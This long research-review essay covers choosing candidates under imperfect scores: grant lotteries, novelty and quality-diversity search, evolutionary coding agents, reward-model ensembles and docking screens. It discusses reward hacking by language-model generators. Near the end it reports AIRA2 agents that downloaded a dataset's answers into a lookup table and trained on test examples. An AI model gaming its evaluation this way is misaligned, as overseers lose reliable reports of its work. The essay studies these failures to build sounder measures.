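Even when reviewers disagree, their average score can still predict a grant's results. The main dispute about this concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives applications a percentile score, where lower is better. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 found that reviewers did add information. Compared with grants from the same committee and year, and after accounting for the applicants' earlier record, grants scored about ten points worse produced, on average, 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer very highly cited papers and 14% fewer patents.

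In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall objected that many of these grants had scores that would no longer win funding. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better and found that the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If only half of these grants could have been funded, a grant in the top half by citations would have had a 58% chance of funding when chosen by score, compared with 50% in a lottery. Only grants in the best two percentiles or so earned significantly more citations than those with worse scores. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

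Both sets of numbers can be right, because citations vary so widely that scores can predict very little about any one grant and still be informative on average. In Fang and colleagues' own data, each percentile point of improvement in score was associated with 9.6 more citations. Funding the better-scoring half would therefore have yielded about 45 more citations per grant than a random draw. The average grant received roughly 300, so this is a useful gain for a funder that makes thousands of grants. Some of the gain may be spurious, because Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award, and newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations per paper.

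Studies of funded grants also underestimate how informed reviewers are, because they leave out rejected applications. In Fang and colleagues' sample, the correlation between score and citations was about 0.09. Under the normal model, that would correspond to about 0.19 across all applications, which is still weak.

Citations are also only a proxy for research value, and a biased one if fame attracts both good reviews and citations. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that this bias could explain why scores predict anything within the top 2%. Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers only identify the top 20% of applications, and that the NIH then choose among them at random or by its programme priorities. Their evidence supports this if ranking those applications takes a lot of work, but it doesn't show that a random choice would fund better research.

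### What the trials measured

The British Academy's lottery attracted more applicants, with applications rising from about 600 per round before the trial to more than 1,100 by early 2025. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…?* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) used two of the Academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison and put the increase at about 500 people a year. Emond, who runs the Academy's research funding, says many researchers used to rule themselves out because they assumed applicants from leading universities would take all the grants.

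The winners became more varied as well. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Most of that increase came from a rise in their share of applications, from 13% to 19%. If their success rate relative to other applicants had not changed, they would have won about 16% of awards. The share going to independent researchers or to institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose less, from 85% to 87%.

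More applicants also mean more work. If the budget stays the same while applications rise by 70%, the average success rate falls by about 40%, and more people write proposals that are not funded. Reviewers save time overall only if checking an application against a threshold takes less than about 60% of the time ranking it took. Anna Vignoles, director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps to fund the grants, says the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers, but she gives no figure.

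A German foundation for innovation in higher education held its lottery first, and only applicants who won the draw could submit a full proposal for review. *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), on the Chinese website 虎嗅网, reports that the estimated economic cost of the process fell by about 68% and the share of women among funded applicants rose from 38% to about 47%. This design saves the most work, but it discards proposals before any expert has judged them.

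The Volkswagen Foundation is the only one of these funders to have tried both a jury and a lottery on the same applicants. Its *Experiment!* programme, which ran from 2013 to 2021, gave grants of up to €120,000 to risky projects. From 2017, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. The foundation then entered all the fundable proposals, including the jury's picks, in a lottery and drew the same number again. In the first of these rounds, the foundation received 594 applications, and 85 entered the lottery.

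Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of projects in each group led to publications, and that the number of patent applications did not differ. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), from DORA, an organization that promotes fairer research assessment, reports that later funding and careers were also very similar.

This is weak evidence that the research was equally good, partly because an important discovery counts the same as a forgettable paper. The lottery included the jury's picks, so if the later rounds were like the first, about a fifth of the projects drawn by lot were also jury picks. The programme made only 183 grants, some of them before the lottery began. Even with 90 projects in each group, the comparison would have missed a real difference of 14 percentage points about half the time.

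The British Academy has said that three years was too short to judge the research from its trial, because its grants last up to two years. Since chance alone separates the winners from the losers among applications that passed, comparing the two groups could show what the money achieves, but not whether reviewers would have chosen better projects. To test that, a funder would have to use both a lottery and reviewers' choices on one pool, as the Volkswagen Foundation did, and then ask experts to judge the finished work without knowing how each project was chosen.

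Applicants have mostly accepted lotteries. The Volkswagen Foundation received no complaints from applicants, and most applicants surveyed in New Zealand agreed with random selection. Among *Experiment!* grantees, 92% said it promotes equal opportunities, though all of them had won funding. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a small trial at the University of Leeds where people were more worried. Of 26 eligible applications, six went into a draw for a single award. Participants saw modest gains in efficiency and in reducing bias, but some thought the draw unfair, too blunt or a threat to quality.

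### Noise and polish

A lottery stops reviewers from deciding close cases on differences that are mostly noise. Panels spend less time arguing over them, and personal bias is less likely to determine the outcome. The lottery doesn't by itself improve the expected value of the funded research.

A lottery also makes it less worthwhile for applicants to polish a proposal. In a model by Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, each researcher has an idea of value v and decides how strong a proposal, x, to write. The researcher chooses x to maximize

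$$(v_0 + v)\,\eta(x) - (1-k)\,c(v,x),$$

where η(x) is the chance of funding, v₀ is the private reward from winning, such as promotion, and c is the research given up in order to write. Writing also sharpens the idea, which wins back a fraction k of that loss. If a fraction q of proposals qualify for a lottery and a fraction p of all proposals win, the first term shrinks by a factor of p/q. Researchers stand to gain less, so they put less work into writing.

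In this model, the net benefit to science per grant depends only on q. The results below use Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative values, with perfect reviewers and no private rewards.

| Rule | Average value of a funded project | Research given up per grant | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Draw 15% from the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

With these assumed values, the lottery funds worse projects but still leaves science better off. The values are not based on data, and imperfect review would make the competition less wasteful, because polish helps an application less when reviewers can't reliably see it. When Australia's main medical research funder halved the length of its applications, researchers spent more time on them, which supports the idea that the prize drives the effort. None of the lottery trials above shows whether applicants now spend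 less time writing.

In an automated pipeline, polishing matters only if the model generating the proposals adapts to their scores. A language model that gets no feedback on its scores will write the same proposals under any selection rule. If the developer trains it on the scores, or lets an agent see them and revise, it can learn to tailor proposals to the selector, as an applicant does. A lottery among all proposals above a threshold removes the reward for scoring higher.

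Making the prize smaller may have no effect on a generator, though. Researchers respond to a smaller prize because they have better things to do than write proposals, but nothing similar limits a generator unless the developer adds something like a KL penalty. The generator will also still learn to pass the threshold, using an exploit if that is the easiest way. Gross and Bergstrom's model leaves out this danger because, although researchers in it waste time on polish, a better idea always leads to a stronger proposal.

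### Objections to lotteries

Some philosophers of science object to lotteries because a project's value depends on the methods it builds on and the questions it answers, which experts can judge. In a lottery with a threshold, experts do make that judgement, but it only determines which proposals enter the draw. Funders can use more of reviewers' knowledge by funding clear favourites outright or by giving higher-rated proposals better odds. Gross and Bergstrom found that a lottery with several tiers falls between a competition and a simple lottery, both in the value of the projects it funds and in the effort it wastes.

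Another worry is that lotteries encourage weak applications. This doesn't seem to have happened at the British Academy, where about 60% of applications passed the threshold in every round while the number of applications grew. That share should have fallen if the new applicants had been much weaker, unless assessors became more lenient. The Academy did not give a comparable figure from before the lottery, so the first lottery round may already have included more weak applications than earlier rounds.

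Critics also say that a lottery lets funders avoid responsibility, especially when they are spending taxpayers' money. At a 2022 Volkswagen Foundation conference, some researchers who study peer review argued that nothing can replace expert judgement and that funding would be arbitrary without it. In 2012, the economist Pierre Azoulay had answered a similar complaint by saying that the existing system already gambles with careers, "just in a haphazard way" (quoted in Stafford, 2024, *A Partial History of Partial Randomisation*).

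Azoulay's reply is fair about close calls, but people still decide which proposals enter the draw. The SNSF's panels can also decide against a draw and fund none of the borderline proposals. A funder is therefore still responsible for its threshold and the size of the draw, and a developer who added a lottery to a research pipeline would be too.

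## Does searching for variety or novelty avoid the problem?

Searching for variety can stop one exploit from crowding out everything else, but it doesn't distinguish exploits from discoveries. A pipeline that keeps a varied archive and then returns the top scorer is as likely as plain best-of-n to return an exploit. Variety protects true value only if the final choice is based on something other than the proxy. The best-known methods were designed for a different problem, in which the highest score does mark the goal, but favoring higher scores along the way is a poor method of reaching it.

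### Searching for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call an objective *deceptive* if a search that follows it is unlikely to reach the goal. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. You have to push your fingers together to get free, but pushing looks like a step backwards, so a search that rewards only visible progress would keep selecting pulling instead.

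Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores progress and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It repeats these steps:

1. It runs each candidate and records its behaviour, such as where a robot ends up.
2. It measures how far that behaviour is from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past novelties.
3. It adds the candidate to the archive if this distance is above a threshold.
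4. It produces new candidates by altering and combining the most novel ones.
5. It stops if a candidate has reached the goal.

The novelty score of candidate x is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where μ_i is the i-th most similar behaviour seen so far. In a crowded region this average is small, so another robot that gets stuck in a familiar corner earns almost nothing.

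Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes, using the same evolutionary algorithm with different rewards. One version rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, one for ending somewhere new, and one at random. In the easier maze, the first two versions succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the goal-directed search about 56,000. In the harder maze, which had dead ends close to the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The goal-directed search succeeded in three, no better than random selection, which succeeded in four.

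### A deceptive score and a wrong one

The distance score in the maze is deceptive, but a robot can get the highest possible score only by solving the maze. In Smith's DNA-motif searches, by contrast, some of the highest-scoring programs were nearly useless on real DNA. A search that is better at finding high scores therefore solves the problem in the maze but makes the problem in Smith's searches worse.

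Novelty search also needs the objective at its last step, to recognize a solution. In the maze, this check was exact. If a faulty sensor had instead reported success whenever a robot got stuck in one particular corner, novelty search would have tried that corner as it explored the whole maze, and the run would have ended with a false success.

Novelty search might even find exploits faster than ordinary sampling does, because exploits are unusual and novelty search looks for unusual behaviour. If it raised the rate of exploits from one candidate in 1,000 to one in 100, the chance of finding at least one among 100 candidates would rise from 9.5% to 63%.

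### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search by itself doesn't try to make any candidate good. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which combines variety with a score. MAP-Elites is the standard example of quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of the best overall.

The developer first chooses a score and a few features that define the kinds. For robots, the score could be speed and the features height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid, with a cell for tall, light robots, another for short, heavy ones, and so on. The algorithm then works as follows:

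1. It generates some random candidates and puts each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the top scorer in each cell.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
3. It measures the copy's score and features.
4. It puts the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or the copy outscores the occupant, and otherwise discards it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then returns the whole grid.

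The score determines which candidate holds a cell, but in this basic version it doesn't affect which cell produces the next candidate. A mediocre tall robot in the grid is as likely to be copied and altered as the fastest one. Mouret and Clune argue that this also often leads to a better overall winner, because a good design for one cell may start as an altered copy of a design from another. They describe their experiments as preliminary.

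### How an archive handles exploits

In the earlier one-in-1,000 example, suppose a pipeline sorts 1,000 candidates evenly into 50 kinds of 20 and keeps the best of each. An exploit beats every ordinary candidate of its kind, so each of the 50 winners has about a 2% chance of being an exploit. The archive of winners therefore contains about one exploit on average, and the risk depends on how the archive is used next.

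| What the pipeline returns | Chance of an exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| The archive's top scorer | 63% | 0.21 |
| The winner of a kind chosen at random | 2% | 1.27 |
| A random candidate from the top 50 overall | 2% | 1.41 |

The archive's top scorer is also the top scorer of all 1,000 candidates, so sorting them into kinds makes no difference if the developer picks the top scorer. Choosing a kind at random and taking its top scorer is much safer, but if the kinds are unrelated to quality, this is the same as best-of-20, and the developer could have generated only 20 candidates. Drawing at random from the top 50 overall, as a quantilizer would, does slightly better at the same risk.

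The archive is more useful as a shortlist. If the developer could measure the true value of all 50 winners, the best would be worth about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for the best of all 1,000 candidates. The overall top 50 would be as good a shortlist as long as exploits were this rare.

If exploits are common but similar, the archive has an advantage. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 candidates use the same trick. They fill the overall top 50, so even a perfect evaluation of that shortlist finds nothing good. If all 60 belong to one kind, they take only one place in the archive, and the other 49 go to candidates that don't use the trick. But if the trick works equally well in every kind, exploits take about 71% of the places. The features therefore have to separate candidates by how they get their scores. Sorting programs by length wouldn't do this, because a program that reads the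 test answers can be short or long.

These figures also assume that candidates are independent, but in MAP-Elites they aren't. An exploit in one cell can produce descendants that use the same trick in other cells, where no honest candidate can displace them. If every descendant inherited the trick and landed in a random cell, a single exploit in a 50-cell archive would spread to half the cells after about 220 more candidates, on average, and to all of them after about 450. Real descendants often stay in the parent's cell or lose the trick, which slows the spread, but an archive with few exploits early in a search can still fill with them later.

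### What coding systems use variety for

Developers of evolutionary coding systems want variety mostly to keep the search from settling too early on one approach. FunSearch, which evolved short Python functions, and its successor AlphaEvolve divide their programs into *islands*, populations that evolve separately. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that each island can follow a different direction, and that occasionally exchanging top programs spreads good ideas among them.

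According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve also draws on MAP-Elites, though its developers gave few details. OpenEvolve, the open-source system that Smith tested, works similarly. A new program joins its parent's island and takes a cell in that island's grid if it outscores the occupant. OpenEvolve also keeps a list of the top programs from all islands and uses it to choose parents, which restores some of the selection pressure the grid removes.

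ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, limits the influence of high scores more directly. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give each program a chance of becoming a parent proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F-F_{\text{median}})}} \times \frac{1}{1+N},$$

where F is its score, N is the number of offspring it already has, and λ controls how much scores matter. The first factor is one half for a median program and can never exceed 1. However enormous an exploit's score, it is therefore at most twice as likely to be chosen as a median program with the same number of offspring, and its advantage shrinks with each new one. However, the system also shows the language model some of the top-scoring programs as inspiration, so an exploit can still spread that way.

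A second mechanism filters out near-duplicates before the system spends computing time on them. It converts each new program's code into a list of numbers and compares that list with those of other programs on the same island. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model decides whether the difference is meaningful. When the task was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest total radius, this filter improved results substantially, but the language model's check added little. The weighted choice of parents also beat the strategy of always revising the top-scoring program, which improved results quickly and then stalled.

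*CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two forms of MAP-Elites with a simple rule that admits any program better than the worst one in the population. The system surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites.

A much larger comparison was less favourable. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 sets of search rules on three mathematical problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. They started with a baseline that always revised the best program so far, rebuilt OpenEvolve from it one component at a time, and gave every version the same budget.

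The complete OpenEvolve recipe, with its grid and islands, ranked last, with an estimated 3% chance of beating the baseline on most of the 12 combinations of model and problem. The highest-ranked rule added variety in a much simpler way, by revising the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. Its estimated chance was 91%, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of rules tested. Keeping a larger set of top programs didn't clearly help on any combination.

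The two results may not conflict, since CodeEvolve changed one component of its own system, while Gupta and colleagues tested whole recipes as well as parts. Both studies used variety to help the search reach a higher score. On problems like circle packing, where a program can check the answer directly, a higher score is usually a real improvement. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether variety protects a search whose score is wrong.

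### Do more varied research agents do better?

Machine-learning research is a better test, because a gain in the validation score may not carry over to held-out data. In *FML-bench* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zou, Lam and colleagues compared three agents on eight research tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or learning from few examples. They measured variety by converting the code from each step into numbers and averaging each step's distance from the centre of the run. They concluded that broad exploration contributes to good results.

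The AI Scientist, which tests many separate ideas, won four of the eight tasks when it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Variety and performance rose together on five tasks. The correlation was strongest (0.84) for continual learning, where a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, but it was slightly negative for causality and privacy.

The comparison between agents is weak evidence that variety improves results. Claude Code had the least variety and generally did worse, but it stopped after an average of 7 of its 100 steps, which could explain both. The AI Scientist also produced more varied code with GPT-5 than with Gemini, yet won only one task with GPT-5.

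The scoring also favoured variety. The paper credited each agent with its best test result from any step, so it used the held-out data to select the best attempt. An agent whose attempts vary more in quality will tend to have a higher best result, even if its average is no better. A real pipeline has to find that best attempt using its own validation score.

A larger study by Zou, Lam and colleagues (May 2026), also called *FML-bench*, fixed most of these problems. It compared six agents, all using the same language model and code editor, on 18 tasks. Each agent saw only validation scores, and the final test used the program with the best validation score. Across 324 runs, the earlier measure of variety had a correlation of only 0.09 with improvement on the test, which could easily be chance. The number of distinct groups of solutions, relative to the length of the run, had a correlation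 of 0.01.

Agents did slightly better when they moved far from the starting program and when they explored in only a few directions, but these correlations were also weak (0.12 and 0.14 in magnitude). All of these correlations pool tasks with very different room for improvement, which could hide a benefit on some tasks. The study is still better evidence than the October paper because it measured the result a pipeline would return.

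OpenEvolve shows how an archive can produce the wrong kind of variety. It had the most distinct groups of solutions relative to the length of its runs, but its programs stayed closest to the starting point, and it came fourth of the six. Its grid sorted programs by length and by how much their text differed, so a program could fill a cell without containing a new idea. Also, 70% of its parents came from the list of overall top scorers.

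OpenEvolve also had the largest average gap between validation and test improvement, 0.045, compared with 0.025 for the second version of The AI Scientist. This doesn't suggest that OpenEvolve's archive prevented overfitting. But the measure ignores the direction of the gap, so it also counts cases where a program did better on the test than in validation.

Variety may still help when a search gets stuck. The simplest agent, which kept a change only if it raised the validation score, almost matched the best agent overall. It did very well on tasks where small changes often helped but ranked near the bottom on tasks where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts the same way but explores several branches once progress stalls. Its average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the original six agents. They tested it on the same tasks that had inspired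 it, so the small gain needs to be confirmed on new ones. These results are consistent with variety helping when scores are deceptive.

### Novelty is a proxy too

A developer who replaces a quality score with a novelty score is still selecting on a proxy. Lehman and Stanley call novelty "a proxy for stepping stones", the intermediate results that lead to a goal. Their experiments show how that proxy can fail.

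Removing two outer walls from the harder maze let robots exploit the novelty score by wandering off in slightly different directions outside the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only five of 100 runs, hardly better than goal-directed search, which succeeded in two of 100. Research has few comparable limits, since a language model can always produce another unusual combination of methods that teaches nobody anything.

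Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is defined. In the original maze, it still found solutions when the description distinguished only 16 squares, though it took about three times as long, and it worked well when the description included 200 positions from each robot's path. But when the description was the robot's distance from the goal, success fell to 11 of 40 runs. Robots in completely different places then looked the same, so the search could miss a new route. A person can see which differences matter in a maze, but finding that out is often the purpose of a research project.

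A language model could instead judge whether an idea is new or interesting, but it would have the same weaknesses as language-model reviewers. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) used OpenEvolve to search for ways to match two sets of mathematical objects one to one. The score that decided which program held each cell combined test results with a language model's grade. With a score like this, a program can keep its cell partly by looking convincing to the model. If the model also assigned programs to cells, one trick could win several cells under different descriptions.

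ShinkaEvolve's filter is less exposed to this problem because it only rejects near-copies. A program different enough to pass gains no advantage from being even more unusual, so there is little selection pressure to exploit the novelty measure. However, a program that exploits the quality score can pass the filter as easily as one that doesn't, and the search will then favour it for its high score.

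## Is it better to improve the measure than to limit the search?

Improving the measure is better when a developer knows what is wrong with it, because fixing the flaw lets the search run longer and find better work. A limit is often the only protection against flaws nobody has found yet. The two also work well together, since a better measure makes a looser limit safe.

### Taking the score out of the agent's hands

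A direct test comes from Meta, where Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, revisited the decline that Toledo and colleagues had seen in long runs on machine-learning competitions. In the earlier systems, each agent chose its own validation data, wrote its own scoring code and reported its own result. AIRA2 takes these jobs away from the agent. Before the search begins, the researchers split the labelled data into three parts, and they keep the same split for every program and every run:

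- **Training data (80%).** The agents can see this and use it freely.
- **Search data (10%).** The system scores each program on this data in a separate environment. The agent learns the score but never sees the labels.
- **Selection data (10%).** The search never uses this. The system uses it once, at the end, to choose which program to submit.

The researchers ran AIRA2 on 30 competitions with and without this protocol. The table gives the average percentile rank of the submitted program among the human entrants, where 100 is first place.

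| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden data and outside scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Stopping the self-scoring agents at 24 hours instead of 72 would have gained half a point, far less than the margin of error. Changing the measure gained 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72. The average after three hours with the better measure was slightly higher than after 72 hours with the worse one. The self-scoring runs may have peaked at a time not shown in the table, but the peak would have had to be 15 points above their 24-hour average to match the new protocol at 24 hours.

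Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested whether overfitting had caused the earlier decline. They compared choosing the final program by its score on the search data, which had guided the search, with choosing it by its score on the selection data, which had not. If the search had been overfitting, the programs chosen by their search-data scores should eventually have got worse on the competition's test. But they kept improving, and choosing by the selection data was only marginally better. The researchers concluded that the earlier decline came from noisy, inconsistent evaluation.

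Ordinary noise can't be the whole explanation, because in the normal model described earlier, more selection never lowers expected true value. But in that model, every score has the same amount of error, which isn't the case when agents design their own tests. Suppose one program in 100 has such a small validation set that its score has five times the usual error. Among 10,000 programs, the top scorer would almost always be one of the 100 with these less reliable scores. Its true value would be about 0.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.7 if all the scores were equally reliable. A fixed split prevents this by testing every program on the same examples.

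Some of what the paper calls noise was closer to an exploit. In one competition, an agent's scoring code compared labels stored as text with labels stored as numbers, so a standard software function returned an error of zero whatever the program predicted. A search that used this score would keep an unremarkable program as its best result forever. A time limit does little against this kind of bug because the bug can appear in the first hour.

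The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from fixing the split, hiding the labels or moving the scoring outside. It does suggest that the separate selection data contributed little. That could change as agents get more compute, because true overfitting may then become a problem, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn.

Hiding the labels also works only if the agents can't find them elsewhere. The researchers ran the same system on 20 recent research tasks, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they audited the agents' code by hand, they found problems with five of those 11 results. On a set of questions about financial reports, one agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the answers and built a lookup table, which earned a perfect score. On a language task, every record-beating run had trained on examples from the test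 set. The other three cases were milder. One used a coding model that had probably seen the benchmark during training, and two used models that others had already trained on nearly the same task.

### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues doubt that developers can repair a measure completely, because collecting examples of good answers is much easier than listing every way to fool the scorer. Their penalty for unfamiliar answers, described earlier, doesn't require the developer to know what the exploits are.

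The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics, but the reward model did less well on harder benchmarks. The table gives accuracy when the pipeline picks one of 512 answers.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

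In the last column, the pipeline ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking answer. This worked best on both harder benchmarks, although the researchers had trained the penalty only on school mathematics. Even on school mathematics, the reward model added less than a point. The penalty therefore protected the search largely by overriding the reward model, and a developer with these results should probably look for a different proxy.

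Some of the penalty's benefit may come from favoring properly formatted answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked an answer first out of 1,000 even though it was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty dropped it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but familiar answers tend to follow formatting instructions.

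The penalty worked much better when the small network predicted the reward model's internal representation than when it predicted the output of a random network. With a random network, accuracy on school mathematics at 512 answers was never higher than 74.9%. Giving the small network more capacity improved its predictions but made the penalty slightly worse, because the network began to predict unusual answers well too. The strength of the penalty mattered less, and accuracy stayed around 80% or 81% from a fairly strong penalty up to using the penalty alone.

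### Ensembles

Another partial repair is an *ensemble*, in which several reward models score each candidate and the pipeline uses the average or lowest score. Yu and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that ensembles help reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that they reduce but don't eliminate reward hacking, the selection of answers that exploit the reward model.

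How much an ensemble can help depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Split each member's error into a part that all of them share, with variance σ_s², and a part of its own, with variance σ_o². If k members have equally large errors, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_o^2}{k}.$$

Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the error that they don't share. In the normal model with equal spreads of true value and error, one scorer has a correlation of 0.71 with true value. An ensemble of four reaches 0.89 if its members share none of their error, and 0.78 if they share half the error variance. With half shared, the correlation stays below 0.82 however many members are added.

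Shared mistakes matter even more for exploits. Suppose that two scorers each overrate one candidate in 1,000, independently of each other. Both overrate only one candidate in a million, so a pipeline that uses the lower of the two scores can search a much larger pool. Averaging is less safe, because one enormous score can still lift a candidate's average above that of every accurately scored candidate. But if both scorers overrate the same candidates, the second gives no protection. Two graders built from the same language model probably share many errors, as the control models in molecule design did when they missed the long sulphur chains.

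### What bigger searches did for drug discovery

Drug discovery has the longest record of enlarging the search without improving the measure. Starting in the 1980s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and automated screening later cut the cost of testing them by a factor of ten. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, and drug candidates now fail more often in clinical trials than they did in the 1970s.

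*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) offered an explanation based on *predictive validity*, the correlation between a screening test and the outcome that matters, such as success in patients. Its basic model assumes that test results and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. A candidate passes if its test result is above one threshold, and a passing candidate is a true positive if its outcome is above another. A company that screens more candidates can raise the test threshold and still pass the same number, so this threshold also measures how hard the company is searching.

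Their model gives the following results when one candidate in 100 would succeed.

| Correlation between test and outcome | Successes among the top 1 in 10,000 | Successes among the top 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 57% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as screening 100 times as many candidates. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundredfold increase in screening does almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley point out that many people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 as small, or have no way to measure it, while everyone would notice a tenfold change in throughput. So a company can easily buy faster screening and accept a slightly worse test without realizing that the change is a net loss.

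Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In a version of the model where one candidate in ten is a true positive and each test passes the top tenth, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each true positive it finds. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 need 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 need 70. Both combinations also let through a larger share of failures. A second test can even lower the share of true positives among the candidates that pass, if it agrees closely with the first test but has little connection with the outcome. Pipelines that add a second language-model reviewer to confirm the first run this risk.

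Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best tests become redundant because they lead to good treatments and companies then move on to diseases with worse tests. This is a hypothesis about drug history, and their mathematical model can't show that it happened. The model is better evidence for the general point that a search for rare successes depends heavily on its measure.

### When the top of the list fills with artifacts

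The model has no exploits, so harder selection always helps at least a little. Real screening does have exploits, and *docking* shows their effect on a large scale. A docking program fits a computer model of each molecule into the structure of a protein and scores the fit. Chemists then make and test some of the high-scoring molecules. Since 2016, the number of molecules available for docking has grown from 3.5 million to more than 29 billion, because suppliers now list molecules that nobody has made but that they could make on request.

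Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins and compared random subsets of different sizes. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase in the library. The top molecule's score improved faster, but the molecules at the very top scored well because of gaps in the scoring program, not because they fit the protein unusually well. When the researchers docked 1.3 billion molecules against one protein, more than 98 of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Such artifacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

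The reason is the same as in the one-in-1,000 example. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that outscores everything else, a library of a million contains ten of them, which take ten of the top 100 places. A library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to take all 100.

Correcting the scoring program works for each artifact that chemists have identified, but the corrected program can fail in a new way on the next protein. Artifacts are too rare to appear in the small trial screens that researchers run beforehand, and they differ between proteins. For one protein they were mostly molecules bent into strained shapes, while for another the program underestimated the energy needed to pull the molecule out of water.

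Lyu and colleagues suggest a limit that chemists can use without knowing the flaw. A chemist tests 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on down to rank one million, instead of testing all of the top 100. In simulations of the largest libraries, this cut the share of artifacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It would do less well in the simple example above, where the 10,000 artifacts would fill the first three bands and make up 60 of the 100 molecules tested.

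Spreading the choices loses little in docking because the score stops being informative near the top. For two of the proteins, earlier laboratory tests had shown that the share of molecules that bind rises with the score and then levels off, so a molecule ranked 50,000th may be about as likely to bind as one ranked 50th. Lyu and colleagues note that their method does not address the more common molecules whose scores are somewhat too high, because these are spread throughout the list.

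### Did the larger libraries find better molecules?

Screening larger libraries did yield better molecules, at least for the most closely studied protein, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a screen of 1.7 billion molecules with an earlier one of 99 million. The share of tested molecules that inhibited the enzyme doubled, and the best inhibitors were stronger. The larger screen also found fifty times as many inhibitors, but most of that increase came from testing 1,521 molecules instead of 44.

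The earlier screen found five inhibitors in 44 tests, a rate of 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 25%. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the measured rate stabilized only after several hundred tests. A developer would need about 180 true outcomes for each method to reliably distinguish a rate of 11% from one of 22%. Few research pipelines have that many, so most couldn't tell whether a change to their measure or their limit had doubled their success rate.

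*Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 13.2 billion molecules. Of 187 tested molecules from the new search, 27 were fairly strong inhibitors, compared with 11 of the 187 top-scoring tested molecules from the 1.7-billion screen. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For a second protein, *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports more potent molecules from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of 7 million, although the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

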